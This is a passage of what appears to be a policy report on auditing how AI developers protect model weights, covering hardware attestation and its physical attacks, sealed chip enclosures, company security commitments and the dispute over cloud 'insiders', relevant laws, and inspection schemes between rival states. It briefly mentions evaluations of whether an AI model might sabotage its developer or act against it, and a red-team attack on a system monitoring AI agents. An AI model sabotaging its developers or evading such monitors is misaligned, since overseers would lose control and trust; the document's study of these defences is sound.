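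These certificates protect against a thief who forges a report with the key from a server in a garage, because the report carries that server's number, which isn't on the owner's list. But a report forged with a key taken from a server inside the data centre passes, because that server is on the list. Sakurai leaves this case out of scope and makes the owner responsible for its own building and suppliers. An owner's certificate is also only the audited company's claim about which machines it controls, and the auditor still has to find out how well the company guards them.

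*Attestable Audit* (2026), which proposes running audits of secret software inside trusted execution environments, draws the same lesson from TEE.fail. It recommends that a neutral third party host the machines, so that nobody with physical access has a reason to cheat. A large cloud provider might qualify. Third-party hosting could work for the small number of servers that check the reports, but it is much less practical for the data hall, because the AI company or its landlord needs access to the chips every day.

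### Extending attestation to the whole building

*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposed a way to fill the gap several months before the attacks were made public. Aarne, who works on computing policy at IAPS, argued that operators should be able to prove a data centre's configuration and activity to outsiders, and that this should count as a security property in its own right. His system would combine reports from processors, AI chips and network equipment with evidence about the building from cameras that reveal tampering and access controls that outsiders can verify.

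A repair shows how the records might support each other. Suppose a server stops responding at 3.10 in the morning. The door log shows two technicians entering the hall at 3.25, and a camera with its own signing key records them replacing a network card. At 3.50 the server returns with the same chip identities, one new card and the approved software. A computer could match these records and alert the auditor if, say, a server had been off for 40 minutes without anyone entering the hall. An intruder would have to falsify all the records consistently to deceive the auditor.

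Aarne would like the system to protect privacy, for example by proving a model's general architecture without revealing its weights. He expects it to have commercial appeal, because companies could continuously show customers and regulators that they were meeting security requirements.

He also acknowledged that much of the work remained, including developing the protocols and the physical security technology. Without precise standards, governments cannot require such a system, nor can parties agree on one. This still seems to be the case in late 2026. Chips can attest, and the IAEA's cameras already sign their images, but no operator appears to have combined such parts into a system covering a whole AI data centre.

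The closest project in operation is probably one also called Proof of Cloud, in which human witnesses confirm that a provider controls particular machines. It plans two further tiers, one with a cryptographic link between machine and provider and one with continuous monitoring, but according to the essay it had deployed neither. It has to verify each processor separately, which would be slow at a site with thousands of servers.

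Aarne's system would also depend on the quality of its sensors. A camera in the aisle may record a technician's back for 20 minutes without showing what happened inside the server. Cameras and door controllers are small computers that hold cryptographic keys, so an attacker could try to steal those keys too. The auditor would need to inspect the devices in person occasionally, as the IAEA does.

### Sealed enclosures and checking processors

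Another approach puts the physical protection around the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) develops a design for ARIA, a British government research funder, known as FlexHEG, which adds two components to an AI chip. A "guarantee processor" monitors the chip's activity and checks it against agreed rules, which designated parties can update later. A secure enclosure protects both the chip and the guarantee processor from tampering. The design would be open source, so outsiders could examine it for back doors.

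The enclosure could either show evidence of tampering or respond to it by permanently disabling the chip. Petrie and Aarne think visible evidence is enough for checking how a state or company has used its chips, since a cheat who wants to stay hidden can't risk leaving such evidence on many devices. It isn't enough for protecting weights, because the keys may already have been stolen by the time anyone finds the damage. An operator that wants to protect its weights this way needs an enclosure that disables the chip before the attacker reaches the keys.

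False alarms are also more expensive with that kind. If one enclosure in a thousand reacted to a false alarm each year, a site with 100,000 chips would lose 100 of them a year, worth $3 million at $30,000 each. Petrie and Aarne therefore list rare false alarms among their design goals, along with little effect on cooling, network speed or reliability. As a rough guide, they suggest keeping the extra cost to 1 or 2 per cent normally and 5 per cent if regulations require the system.

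FlexHEG was meant to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies are building this decade. If chip makers build it into their products, adding it to all the leading designs would take an estimated one to four years, and replacing the older chips in leading AI development would take another 2.7 to 3.9. That makes 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a maker starts serious work, so a maker that starts in January 2027 would finish between late 2030 and late 2034.

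Adding separate components to existing chips would be faster. One option is to replace the network card with a version that includes the guarantee processor. Outside companies might be able to make this replacement without the chip maker. But an added component may be easier for an attacker to disconnect than one inside the chip. Current confidential computing also stops other devices from reading the AI chip's memory directly, which some versions of the guarantee processor would need to do.

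FlexHEG is still at the research stage. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use. An undated profile in the PL Network directory describes a team that has shown prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware and raised seed money from philanthropists. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) found that most hardware did not yet have a full set of such controls built in. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked a related device, a tamper-proof module for weights, eighth in importance and treated it as something engineers still have to design and build.

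Nobody has shown that an enclosure can withstand an attack in a state's laboratory. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a workshop report by O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), lists robust protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among the open challenges. According to the summary of a talk at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, existing protections have limits when attackers have unlimited time with the hardware. Attackers get that time by taking a chip off site, so even a good enclosure needs to be in a guarded building.

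Mathematical methods called zero-knowledge proofs might one day make special hardware unnecessary. They let a company prove a statement about a computation without revealing the data. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI at present. They would also be of limited use against theft, because a proof that a company ran the right program doesn't show that nobody copied the weights.

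### What the physical audit now has to catch

Attestation therefore doesn't replace the audit of the building. The auditor can rely on a chip's report only if nobody has had the opportunity to steal its signing key, which depends on doors, guards, cameras and staff. Thiergart and colleagues call physical security the foundation for every other protection in the SL5 draft. In the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya reaches a similar conclusion about checks between rival states. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee tamper-proof hardware against a highly capable attacker, and would continuously monitor who enters a data centre and which devices they touch.

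The audit for chip theft covers many of the same doors and people, but it looks for missing equipment. It may not detect a key theft, which leaves every chip in place and working.

| Event | Audit for chip theft | Audit for weights that relies on attestation |
|---|---|---|
| A technician opens a server for 20 minutes | Passes if all the chips are still there | Needs evidence of what the technician did |
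| A delivery arrives two days late | Passes if the serial numbers match | Needs an inspection for added parts and a reset of the processors' identities |
| The operator sells an old server | Passes if the records show the sale | Needs proof that the operator has withdrawn the server's certificate |

Random sampling works badly because finding a single altered server would require opening nearly all of them. Even this search would fail if the thief had already removed the equipment, because the stolen key continues to work without it. The auditor instead needs a record of every time a server was opened. Sensors on the cases could provide this record, and the auditor could compare it with the repair orders.

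The example site has roughly 3,000 repairs a year. If each takes 20 minutes, the camera footage comes to 1,000 hours, which one person could watch in about seven months, so reviewing all of it is practical. Reviewing a random tenth would give only a one in ten chance of seeing the one repair that mattered. The footage has to show the technician's hands, and a second person should be present in any case.

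Technicians are more of a worry than intruders, because a technician with a valid pass and a real repair order sets off no alarm. In the earlier example of a data hall with three sensors, guards who took ten minutes to arrive had only a 50 per cent chance of interrupting a theft. An intruder who needs 15 minutes at a server gives the same guards time to respond to an alarm from any of the sensors, which raises the chance to 97 per cent.

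If somebody has opened a server without a witness, the operator can treat its keys as stolen. On Intel's processors, a factory reset creates a new identity, and reports forged under the old one fail the ownership check. Sakurai's scheme also lets the owner withdraw a certificate without waiting for the maker. Both measures have to come before the thief uses the stolen key. Until someone has inspected and reset a server that has been opened, the broker should therefore refuse to send it the key to the weights.

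## What AI companies claim about weight security and who has checked it

Most leading AI developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities they test their models for and the protections they will apply if a model has them. Weight security is usually one of those protections. Each company writes its own framework, and some are much more specific than others about which attackers they expect to keep out.

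### The attackers each company has in mind

Anthropic gives the most detail. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic describes a security programme that protects weights under its ASL-3 standard against "most non-state attackers", including cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It leaves out three groups:

- state programmes that target Anthropic specifically
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, which can build attacks from previously unknown software flaws
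- sophisticated insiders, meaning insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access

Anthropic doesn't claim to meet a RAND security level. The attackers covered by its ASL-3 standard resemble those in RAND's SL3, which covers criminal syndicates and insiders. But SL3 includes insiders with significant access, and ASL-3 excludes the insiders with the most access. A site could therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

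According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic wrote that no leading developer, itself included, can yet withstand sophisticated insiders or states with novel attacks. It expects defending against them to get harder, partly because its new computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies. It also thinks that closing off other ways to misuse a model, for example by vetting customers more strictly, makes stealing the weights more attractive. In its latest safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) promises to keep its protections at least as rigorous as they are now, but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

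RAND's scale appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, but only among its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic thinks developers would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate the work of top research teams. It does not commit to reaching that level alone. This is a change of approach. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had previously promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time.

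Google DeepMind makes more use of RAND's levels. The September 2025 version of its framework recommends a security level for each dangerous ability, mostly SL2 for abilities that criminals might misuse, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. These recommendations don't amount to a claim that Google's own data centres have reached any of those levels, so an auditor would have nothing to check until Google made one.

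OpenAI's April 2025 framework uses its own scale, on which a model with "High" capability needs "High" security controls. The company describes these controls by type, such as access management and layered defences, rather than by the attacker they should stop. They include regular validation by third-party auditors. In August 2025, xAI stated that its security was sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. In its 2025 framework, Meta promises to protect its riskiest models against hacking and theft but doesn't specify which attackers it has in mind.

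Anthropic's claim is the easiest of these to test because it specifies which attackers it covers and which it doesn't. But close readers disagreed about whether it covered staff at the companies that host Anthropic's models.

### The dispute over Anthropic's cloud providers

The disputed text is version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard, which required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers it listed included corporate espionage teams.

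Version 2.2 changed a footnote about insiders. The previous version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic (2026) calls this "a minor revision" in its log of policy versions. Some critics took the timing as a hint that the company couldn't have met the old wording, but no outsider could check.

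In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking even the revised policy. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, reasoned as follows:

1. Anthropic promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and nothing in the policy exempts teams at Google, Amazon or Microsoft.
2. Customers can use Claude in many of those companies' cloud regions, so copies of the weights must be in many of their ordinary data centres.
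3. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, its team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. It could alter the access logs, or quietly redirect a new copy of the model to a machine of its choice.
4. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights from a running machine.

For the last step, Habryka pointed to Anthropic's own paper on what it would take to protect a model on somebody else's hardware. Most of the measures in it were not standard practice in data centres. In the two months before the post, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail had also shown how cheaply someone with physical access to a server could defeat its processor's protections.

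Habryka considered two ways the policy might exempt the cloud companies. First, it excludes about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. But a machine's own host wouldn't need unknown software flaws to attack it, and if Amazon and Google were on the list, many other companies with similar hacking ability would probably belong there too. Second, the policy uses the word "insiders", but Habryka and everyone he had asked took that to mean people who work at Anthropic.

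Two Anthropic employees replied. Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, wrote that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models, including cloud platforms, and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky wrote that the attack Habryka described was outside the policy's scope, because the May change excluded sophisticated insiders. The two answers are compatible if Anthropic applies the same protections everywhere but doesn't expect them to stop a host's executives. Clinton later confirmed that he also thought the May change dealt with the objection.

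The argument was therefore about the meaning of "insider". Habryka objected that if executives at other companies counted as insiders, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to the heads of its competitors, with only a promise not to use them, and still be in compliance. Karnofsky replied by citing the US government's cybersecurity agency, whose definition of an insider covers anyone with authorised access to an organisation's resources, including people it doesn't employ. He thought this was a natural category because all such people are hard to defend against for the same reasons.

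They also disagreed about how many people the exclusion covered. Habryka estimated 2,000 to 3,000 under Karnofsky's reading, whereas he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka answered that the policy's test was access to systems that process the weights, and that many more people have this access than are allowed to read the weights.

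The risk of theft depends heavily on how many people have access to the weights. If, for illustration, each person with access had a one in 10,000 chance of stealing them in a given year, the chance of a theft that year would be about 0.7 per cent with 75 people and about 22 per cent with 2,500.

Karnofsky also doubted that cloud companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve of it. Habryka also thought such theft unlikely. He guessed there was a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, and about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. Karnofsky's case on motive seems fairly strong, since a cloud company caught stealing from a customer would lose many others. But it shows only that the risk is small, and the policy promised protection against corporate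 spies without excluding unlikely attackers.

Defenders of the cloud companies made a different objection, that physical access to a server doesn't necessarily let someone read the data on it. Amazon states that its Nitro system gives its staff no way to access customers' data, whatever their privileges. NCC Group, a security consultancy, reviewed the design and found no gap that would undermine the claim. This is better evidence than most companies offer, and it probably does rule out snooping by a curious administrator. It is less reassuring about a team that can take the hardware apart on its executives' orders, because a design review doesn't test whether the hardware can withstand physical attacks in a laboratory.

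Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, but the Risk Report it published under the new version still doesn't specify whose staff count as insiders. The report's ten security controls do little to clarify this. They include a second employee's approval for access to weights, hourly logins for privileged accounts and a ban on unapproved software on staff devices, along with the outflow limits discussed earlier. None of the ten is aimed at someone tampering with hardware in another company's data hall, although Anthropic lists physical attacks as one of six types of attack it considered.

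Anthropic's current policy recommends an industry-wide regime in which companies that accept credible outside governance would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. No such regime exists yet, but if Google, Amazon and Microsoft all joined one, Habryka's objection would be much weaker.

### What an auditor would have needed

Habryka argued from public information, such as lists of cloud regions, and Anthropic's staff couldn't discuss their partners. An auditor with access to both Anthropic and its partners could have checked much more.

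| Question | Evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Whom did Anthropic mean by "insiders"? | Its internal threat model and its reasons for the May 2025 change, both written before the dispute | Anthropic |
| Where does anyone decrypt the weights? | A list of every site and type of machine that runs Claude | Anthropic and the cloud companies |
| How many cloud staff can reach those machines? | Door records and administrator accounts, and the names of those who can change either | The cloud companies |
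| Could such a person copy the weights? | An attack exercise with full physical access to an identical rack | The cloud companies, which would have to supply the rack |
| Would Anthropic notice? | Cameras and logs that the cloud company's executives cannot alter | Possibly nobody |

The 2025 policy required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment". The auditor could start by checking in that document whether Anthropic treated cloud staff as attackers to be stopped, as Habryka read the standard, or as insiders, as Karnofsky did. This would take an afternoon and wouldn't require a visit to a data centre.

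The attack exercise matters most for the security of the weights. If a strong team spent two months with an identical rack and failed to extract the weights, Anthropic would have a good case under either reading. If the team extracted them within a week, the company could still be in compliance, but only because of how it defined one word. The exercise could use random numbers instead of a real model's weights, which should make it easier to get permission.

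The hardest part to establish is whether Anthropic would notice a theft. In Habryka's scenario the cloud company is the suspect, and it also owns the cameras, the door records and most of the logs. Inspectors looking for diverted chips have the same problem when they rely on an operator's stock list. An auditor checking a claim about ordinary theft can assume the host wants the thief caught, but here the auditor would need evidence the host can't edit. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras or tamper-proof logs in its partners' buildings, or could confirm where its servers physically were.

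An auditor Anthropic hires also has no automatic right to enter Google's premises. Anthropic would have to obtain that right in its contract with each host, preferably before sending the host any weights.

The balance may shift as Anthropic builds its own data centres, where it could let auditors in without asking anyone else's permission. On 19 October 2026 the company added physical security and the security of its computing platforms to a list of improvements due by July 2027. It cited the growth of its own sites and of "bare-metal" deployments, in which it runs its software directly on the machine without the provider's usual layer in between. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of the list, so it could meet its target and still leave some items undone.

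### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the only one of the three main laws that directly requires companies to protect their models. A company whose general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", a category that in practice covers the leading models, must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but the Act doesn't define "adequate".

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must state a security goal naming the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. An appendix lists safeguards, including a register of every device and place that holds the weights. An auditor of a developer with several sites would want to see that register first. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the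 safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

An earlier draft of the code set RAND's SL3 or the equivalent as the minimum. The final text dropped that minimum, so each company chooses its own security goal. Companies are also exempt from the security commitment for any model weaker than one the public can already download.

The code encourages outside security reviews, which its appendix lists among the methods of assurance, but signatories may substitute other measures that achieve the same objective. Signatories report to the European Commission's AI Office, which has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and fine companies, but it has no duty to inspect data centres. Signatories must also report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning about it.

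California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights against being altered or moved by insiders or outsiders. They must also describe their use of outside assessors, but they don't have to use any. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits of developers' compliance, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

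Disclosures have some legal force because California's SB 53 forbids large developers to depart from their published frameworks or make materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A dispute like the one over "insiders" could therefore end up in court, but the case might not depend on the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, because Anthropic addresses its SB 53 duties in a separate compliance document.

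The law requires developers to report the theft of weights only if the theft results in death or injury. If a spy copied a model and used it quietly, the developer would not have to report the theft, even if it found out the next day.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to apply from January 2027. Its negotiated final version closely follows the Californian law, so it too requires developers to publish their approach to security but doesn't require an outside check. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new state office will oversee them. The office could eventually provide outside scrutiny, but it would first need staff who know how to test a data centre.

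### What outsiders have reviewed and published

No AI company appears to have published an outside audit of how well it protects its model weights. Companies hire auditors and attack teams, and Anthropic says it has tried to align its programme broadly with SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. But companies normally show SOC 2 reports only to customers who agree to keep them confidential, and neither standard requires testing a site against a specified attacker.

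The published outside reviews are about dangers other than weight theft. Most come from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. In March 2026 METR (2026) published its review of an Anthropic report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR had seen the unredacted text and other private material. A second METR review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated R&D was very low. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot exercise on AI agents acting against their developers, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

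These reviews show that a company can give outsiders access to its secrets and let them disagree with it publicly. Weight security could, in principle, be reviewed the same way.

One METR exercise came closer to a security test. A METR employee spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. But testing the monitoring of agents doesn't show whether a thief could copy a terabyte of weights.

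Anthropic's policy allows for broader reviews but rarely requires them. The company must commission a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version couldn't judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses members of Anthropic's board, has also been able to request a review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the trust had not done so for the August report. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), a commentary on the August report, urges the trust to request one next time. The August report does include a review by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so this isn't an outside review.

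A full review would cover weight security, since Risk Reports have to describe it and Anthropic must share every section with at least one reviewer. But the reviewer would be assessing a document, and might have no experience of testing locks or networks, because under the policy reviewers should be experts in testing models for dangerous abilities. Roughly once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. That review expressly excludes the quality of the results, so its reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had published its security section on time even if the controls described there had failed.

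Such failures can last a long time. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological misuse were off for all traffic from outside firms that rate its models' answers. The August commentary puts this at about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught, so nobody saw a drop in alerts. Anthropic found and disclosed the fault. The filters do not protect weights, but the company wrongly believed for eleven months that a control was working. An outside tester could have found the problem in minutes by sending a request that the filters should have blocked.

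### Resident assessors

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both went further and let outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff had access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what they publish but has no veto. Its other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support such arrangements, including who should pay the assessors and how to protect their independence.

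In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Neither company appears to have explicitly included weight security in the assessors' job. All four organisations are known for studying how AI models behave or work internally, not for testing the security of buildings or networks. The assessors can also only publish their findings, whereas the bank examiners Anthropic compares them to have the backing of a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices.

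Access like an employee's could still help METR check weight security. Its staff might be able to read the threat model, count the people who can approve access to weights, and see the caveats that Anthropic redacted from the public list of controls. They could also ask for the document on partners' data centres and find out what Anthropic meant by "insiders". To test whether cloud staff could copy the weights, they would need a hardware attack team and permission from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which Anthropic can't grant.

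## Auditing between states that distrust each other

When Scher and Thiergart contrasted chips with weights, they were considering an agreement in which two rival states limit AI and check each other's data centres. Each state has to admit inspectors from the country most likely to steal its models, whereas a company that wants an audit can choose a firm it trusts and sue if the firm leaks its secrets.

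### The inspector as a threat

Counting chips reveals little. An inspector who checks whether 300 chips are present learns only whether each one is there and roughly how big the site is. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues consider a list of who owns which chips much less sensitive than a record of what the chips are doing. The list could help an enemy choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Watching the exits, as American inspectors did at a Soviet missile factory, reveals equally little.

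To judge how well a site protects its weights, an inspector needs to know where the copies are, which network links reach them, who can approve a transfer, and what faults the operator's own testers have found. A spy planning a theft would want the same information. An outflow limit meant to stop someone taking a terabyte of weights wouldn't stop an inspector from memorising a page of notes about one badly configured server, which might be enough to begin an attack.

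A thorough audit is more dangerous to the host than a superficial one because it finds more weaknesses that a rival could exploit. When a company hires an auditor, the list of weaknesses is the most useful part of the report because the company can fix them. When the auditors come from a rival state, the host must prevent them from taking that list out of the building.

States have used inspections for spying. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that US spies had worked undercover in the United Nations teams looking for banned weapons in Iraq. The *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had also hidden eavesdropping equipment in the teams' remote monitoring system. These were UN inspections, so having an international body carry out the audits doesn't remove the risk of spying.

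In a design for checks between rival states, written for MIRI, Cankaya treats both sides as attackers. The host state may conspire with its companies to hide forbidden work, and the inspecting state may conspire with its own companies to steal weights, code and training data.

Even a chip count needs precautions, because a visitor who can touch a server may be able to extract its secret keys, as WireTap and similar attacks showed. A sensible host wouldn't let foreign inspectors handle a running server. Its own technicians could remove the servers the inspectors choose, take out the drives, and bring the machines to a separate room for testing. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear arms control the host's representatives accompany inspectors at all times.

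### Access room by room

Chemical inspectors face a similar difficulty, because a factory may have commercial or military secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection. The host may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers, remove papers and restrict the analysis of samples. It can also ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If it keeps them out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to answer their concerns another way.

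The centrifuges that enrich uranium are a closer equivalent to model weights, since their design would help a country build a bomb. At some enrichment plants, IAEA inspectors may enter the centrifuge halls at about two hours' notice. They look for changes such as altered piping, but they don't get to study the centrifuges.

In a data centre, inspectors could use such an arrangement to count the cables that pass through the wall of the weight store, watch guards search staff at the door, and time how long a file of random data takes to pass through the outflow limit. None of this would help a thief much, since knowing that a link carries one megabit a second doesn't make it faster. A firewall's settings or its administrators' names would be far more useful to a thief. A host that expects foreign inspectors therefore has good reason to choose protections that still work when an enemy understands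 them, such as a sealed device that caps the outflow, which is much easier to show to a rival than forty software controls.

Covering equipment to protect secrets can also hide security weaknesses. A forgotten maintenance link might run behind the one rack that the host has covered. States also have little experience of negotiating access during a serious dispute. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member demanded a challenge inspection.

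### Machines that report only an agreed result

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal scheme as one that demonstrates compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. Nuclear disarmament researchers have tried to build machines that do this, so that inspectors can confirm that an object is a warhead without learning how it works. Cankaya cites CIVET, which analyses radiation measurements on simple hardware, using software that both sides developed, and gives inspectors only a yes or no answer. A related system, TRIS, uses custom electronics for a single comparison.

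For AI, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose placing a network tap on every data-carrying wire between a cluster of chips and the outside world. A tap is a device that copies passing traffic. Combined with the rest of the MIRI design, it would work as follows:

1. The tap divides the traffic into pieces and computes a hash of each one.
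2. Only the hashes leave the site. A glass splitter sends the same signal to both states, and the host removes any variation in timing that could carry a hidden message.
3. The host computes the hashes again from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.
4. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the host delivers the original data to a sealed audit room on its own site.
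5. Computers in the room confirm that the data match the hashes, run the AI model again to see whether it produces the same output, and release only an agreed result.

The taps are meant to check what the chips have been doing, but they would also make it harder for the host to send out a secret copy of the weights. Suppose a site produces a million tokens a second, which is about 173 gigabytes a day at two bytes per token. If the host adds a terabyte of weights to this traffic over 100 days, the weights make up about 5.5 per cent of the outgoing data. Inspectors who challenge 54 equal-sized pieces at random then have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that contains weights. If the host spreads the transfer over a year, inspectors need to challenge about 190 pieces to have the same chance.

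This would give auditors something like a stock count for weights, which they otherwise lack, so that they could detect a theft afterwards. It works only if the copy leaves through a tapped wire, so guards still have to stop people from carrying out drives. The audit room must also reproduce the model's output exactly, because any unexplained difference could carry hidden data. Cankaya would therefore have the operator record details such as the chip type, the software version and the number of requests processed together.

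Neither state has to trust the other's processors, which is an advantage because processors are hard to check. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits. An electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the change. According to Cankaya, arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In the MIRI design, both sides need to inspect only optical parts such as splitters and one-way links. Inspectors can examine these under a microscope or take a few to a laboratory.

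A hash that doesn't match may indicate cheating, but a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit could also cause it. The agreement will soon collapse if the inspecting state treats every fault as a violation, but accepting every excuse would let the host cheat and blame the equipment. Cankaya suggests measuring the usual rate of false alarms and agreeing in advance on how to investigate. Baker and colleagues list possible steps, from a request for clarification to a temporary shutdown of the chips.

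### Computing sites that both sides trust

The audit room would contain at least three small groups of computers from different suppliers. The host, the inspecting state and a third party would each trust a different group. Every group would run the same check on the same data, and a result would leave the room only if the results from all the groups matched. Cankaya thinks three racks might be enough, and guards could watch a room that small much more closely than a whole data centre.

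A dishonest computer could still leak one bit each time it deliberately disagreed with the others. Leaking a terabyte of weights this way would take eight trillion disagreements, but a 256-bit encryption key would take only 256. The two states would need to agree on how many disagreements to tolerate before they investigate.

Baker and colleagues also consider a "trusted cluster" away from the host's data centre, with an inner and an outer security area. The inspecting state supplies, guards and operates the computers, so it knows that the tests run without tampering. People whom the host trusts control the surrounding area. They block radio signals, monitor the cables, supervise the operators and search them for storage devices when they leave. Somebody could still bribe a guard, but the host already runs that risk at its own data centres.

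The parties could, in principle, use such a site to assess how well the weights are protected. The host would load its network plans, software settings and access lists, and a program would search them for routes to the weights. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents might eventually carry out open-ended checks, partly because the parties can wipe an agent's memory afterwards, which they can't do with a human inspector.

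Even a one-word result would be useful to a rival, because the inspecting state would learn from a "fail" that there is a way in and that its hackers should keep looking. The host would therefore want to run the same test privately and fix any faults before the official one. A "pass" applies only to the plans the host submitted, so inspectors would still have to compare those plans with the cables in the building.

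### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues drew on interviews with 18 experts to describe six largely independent ways of checking how a state uses its AI chips. They call these "layers" because each could, if fully developed, detect a violation without the others. They mention that some layers could also help with the general cybersecurity of AI companies, which they did not set out to cover. The last column of the table applies all six to weight protection.

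| Layer | Readiness | Use for checking weight protection |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into AI chips | Present in some chips, but unlikely to withstand a state | Could show which chips are able to decrypt the weights |
| Network taps | Ordinary taps exist; secure ones and the analysis need work | Could reveal unexplained transfers |
| Analogue sensors, such as power meters | The methods for interpreting the readings are incomplete | Very little, because copying a file uses hardly any power |
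| Whistleblower programmes | Could start soon, with uncertain results | Staff could report that the operator ignores its own rules |
| Interviews with staff | Could start soon, with uncertain results | Inconsistent answers could expose false claims |
| National intelligence | Already in use, with uncertain results | Repeated failure to steal the weights suggests that they are well protected |

An intelligence service that has been trying to steal the weights may know more about how well they are protected than any inspector. It is unlikely to share what it knows, and if it did, only its own government might believe it.

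The layers that depend on people are less useful for detecting the copying of weights than for detecting large training projects. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A state that secretly trained a comparable model would have to keep many people quiet, whereas copying the weights might take only one person with a drive.

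Most of the layers would also miss someone running the copy, because they target work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, and a finished model can run on far fewer. Baker and colleagues think chip features and network taps might reveal use on this smaller scale, but only on chips that have them. An agreement that restricts how a model is used therefore depends heavily on keeping its weights inside the monitored site.

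### Why a rival would want the weights protected

A state has reason to care whether its rival's models are safe from theft, partly because it can't monitor a model if there are copies elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping a model's weights inside one or a few closely monitored data centres, which they rate as achievable in one to five years. The protection would have to stop the host state's own officials, as well as outsiders, from taking the weights. A company's security staff normally work for the people in charge, so inspectors would want to know whether a minister could order a copy and get it past them.

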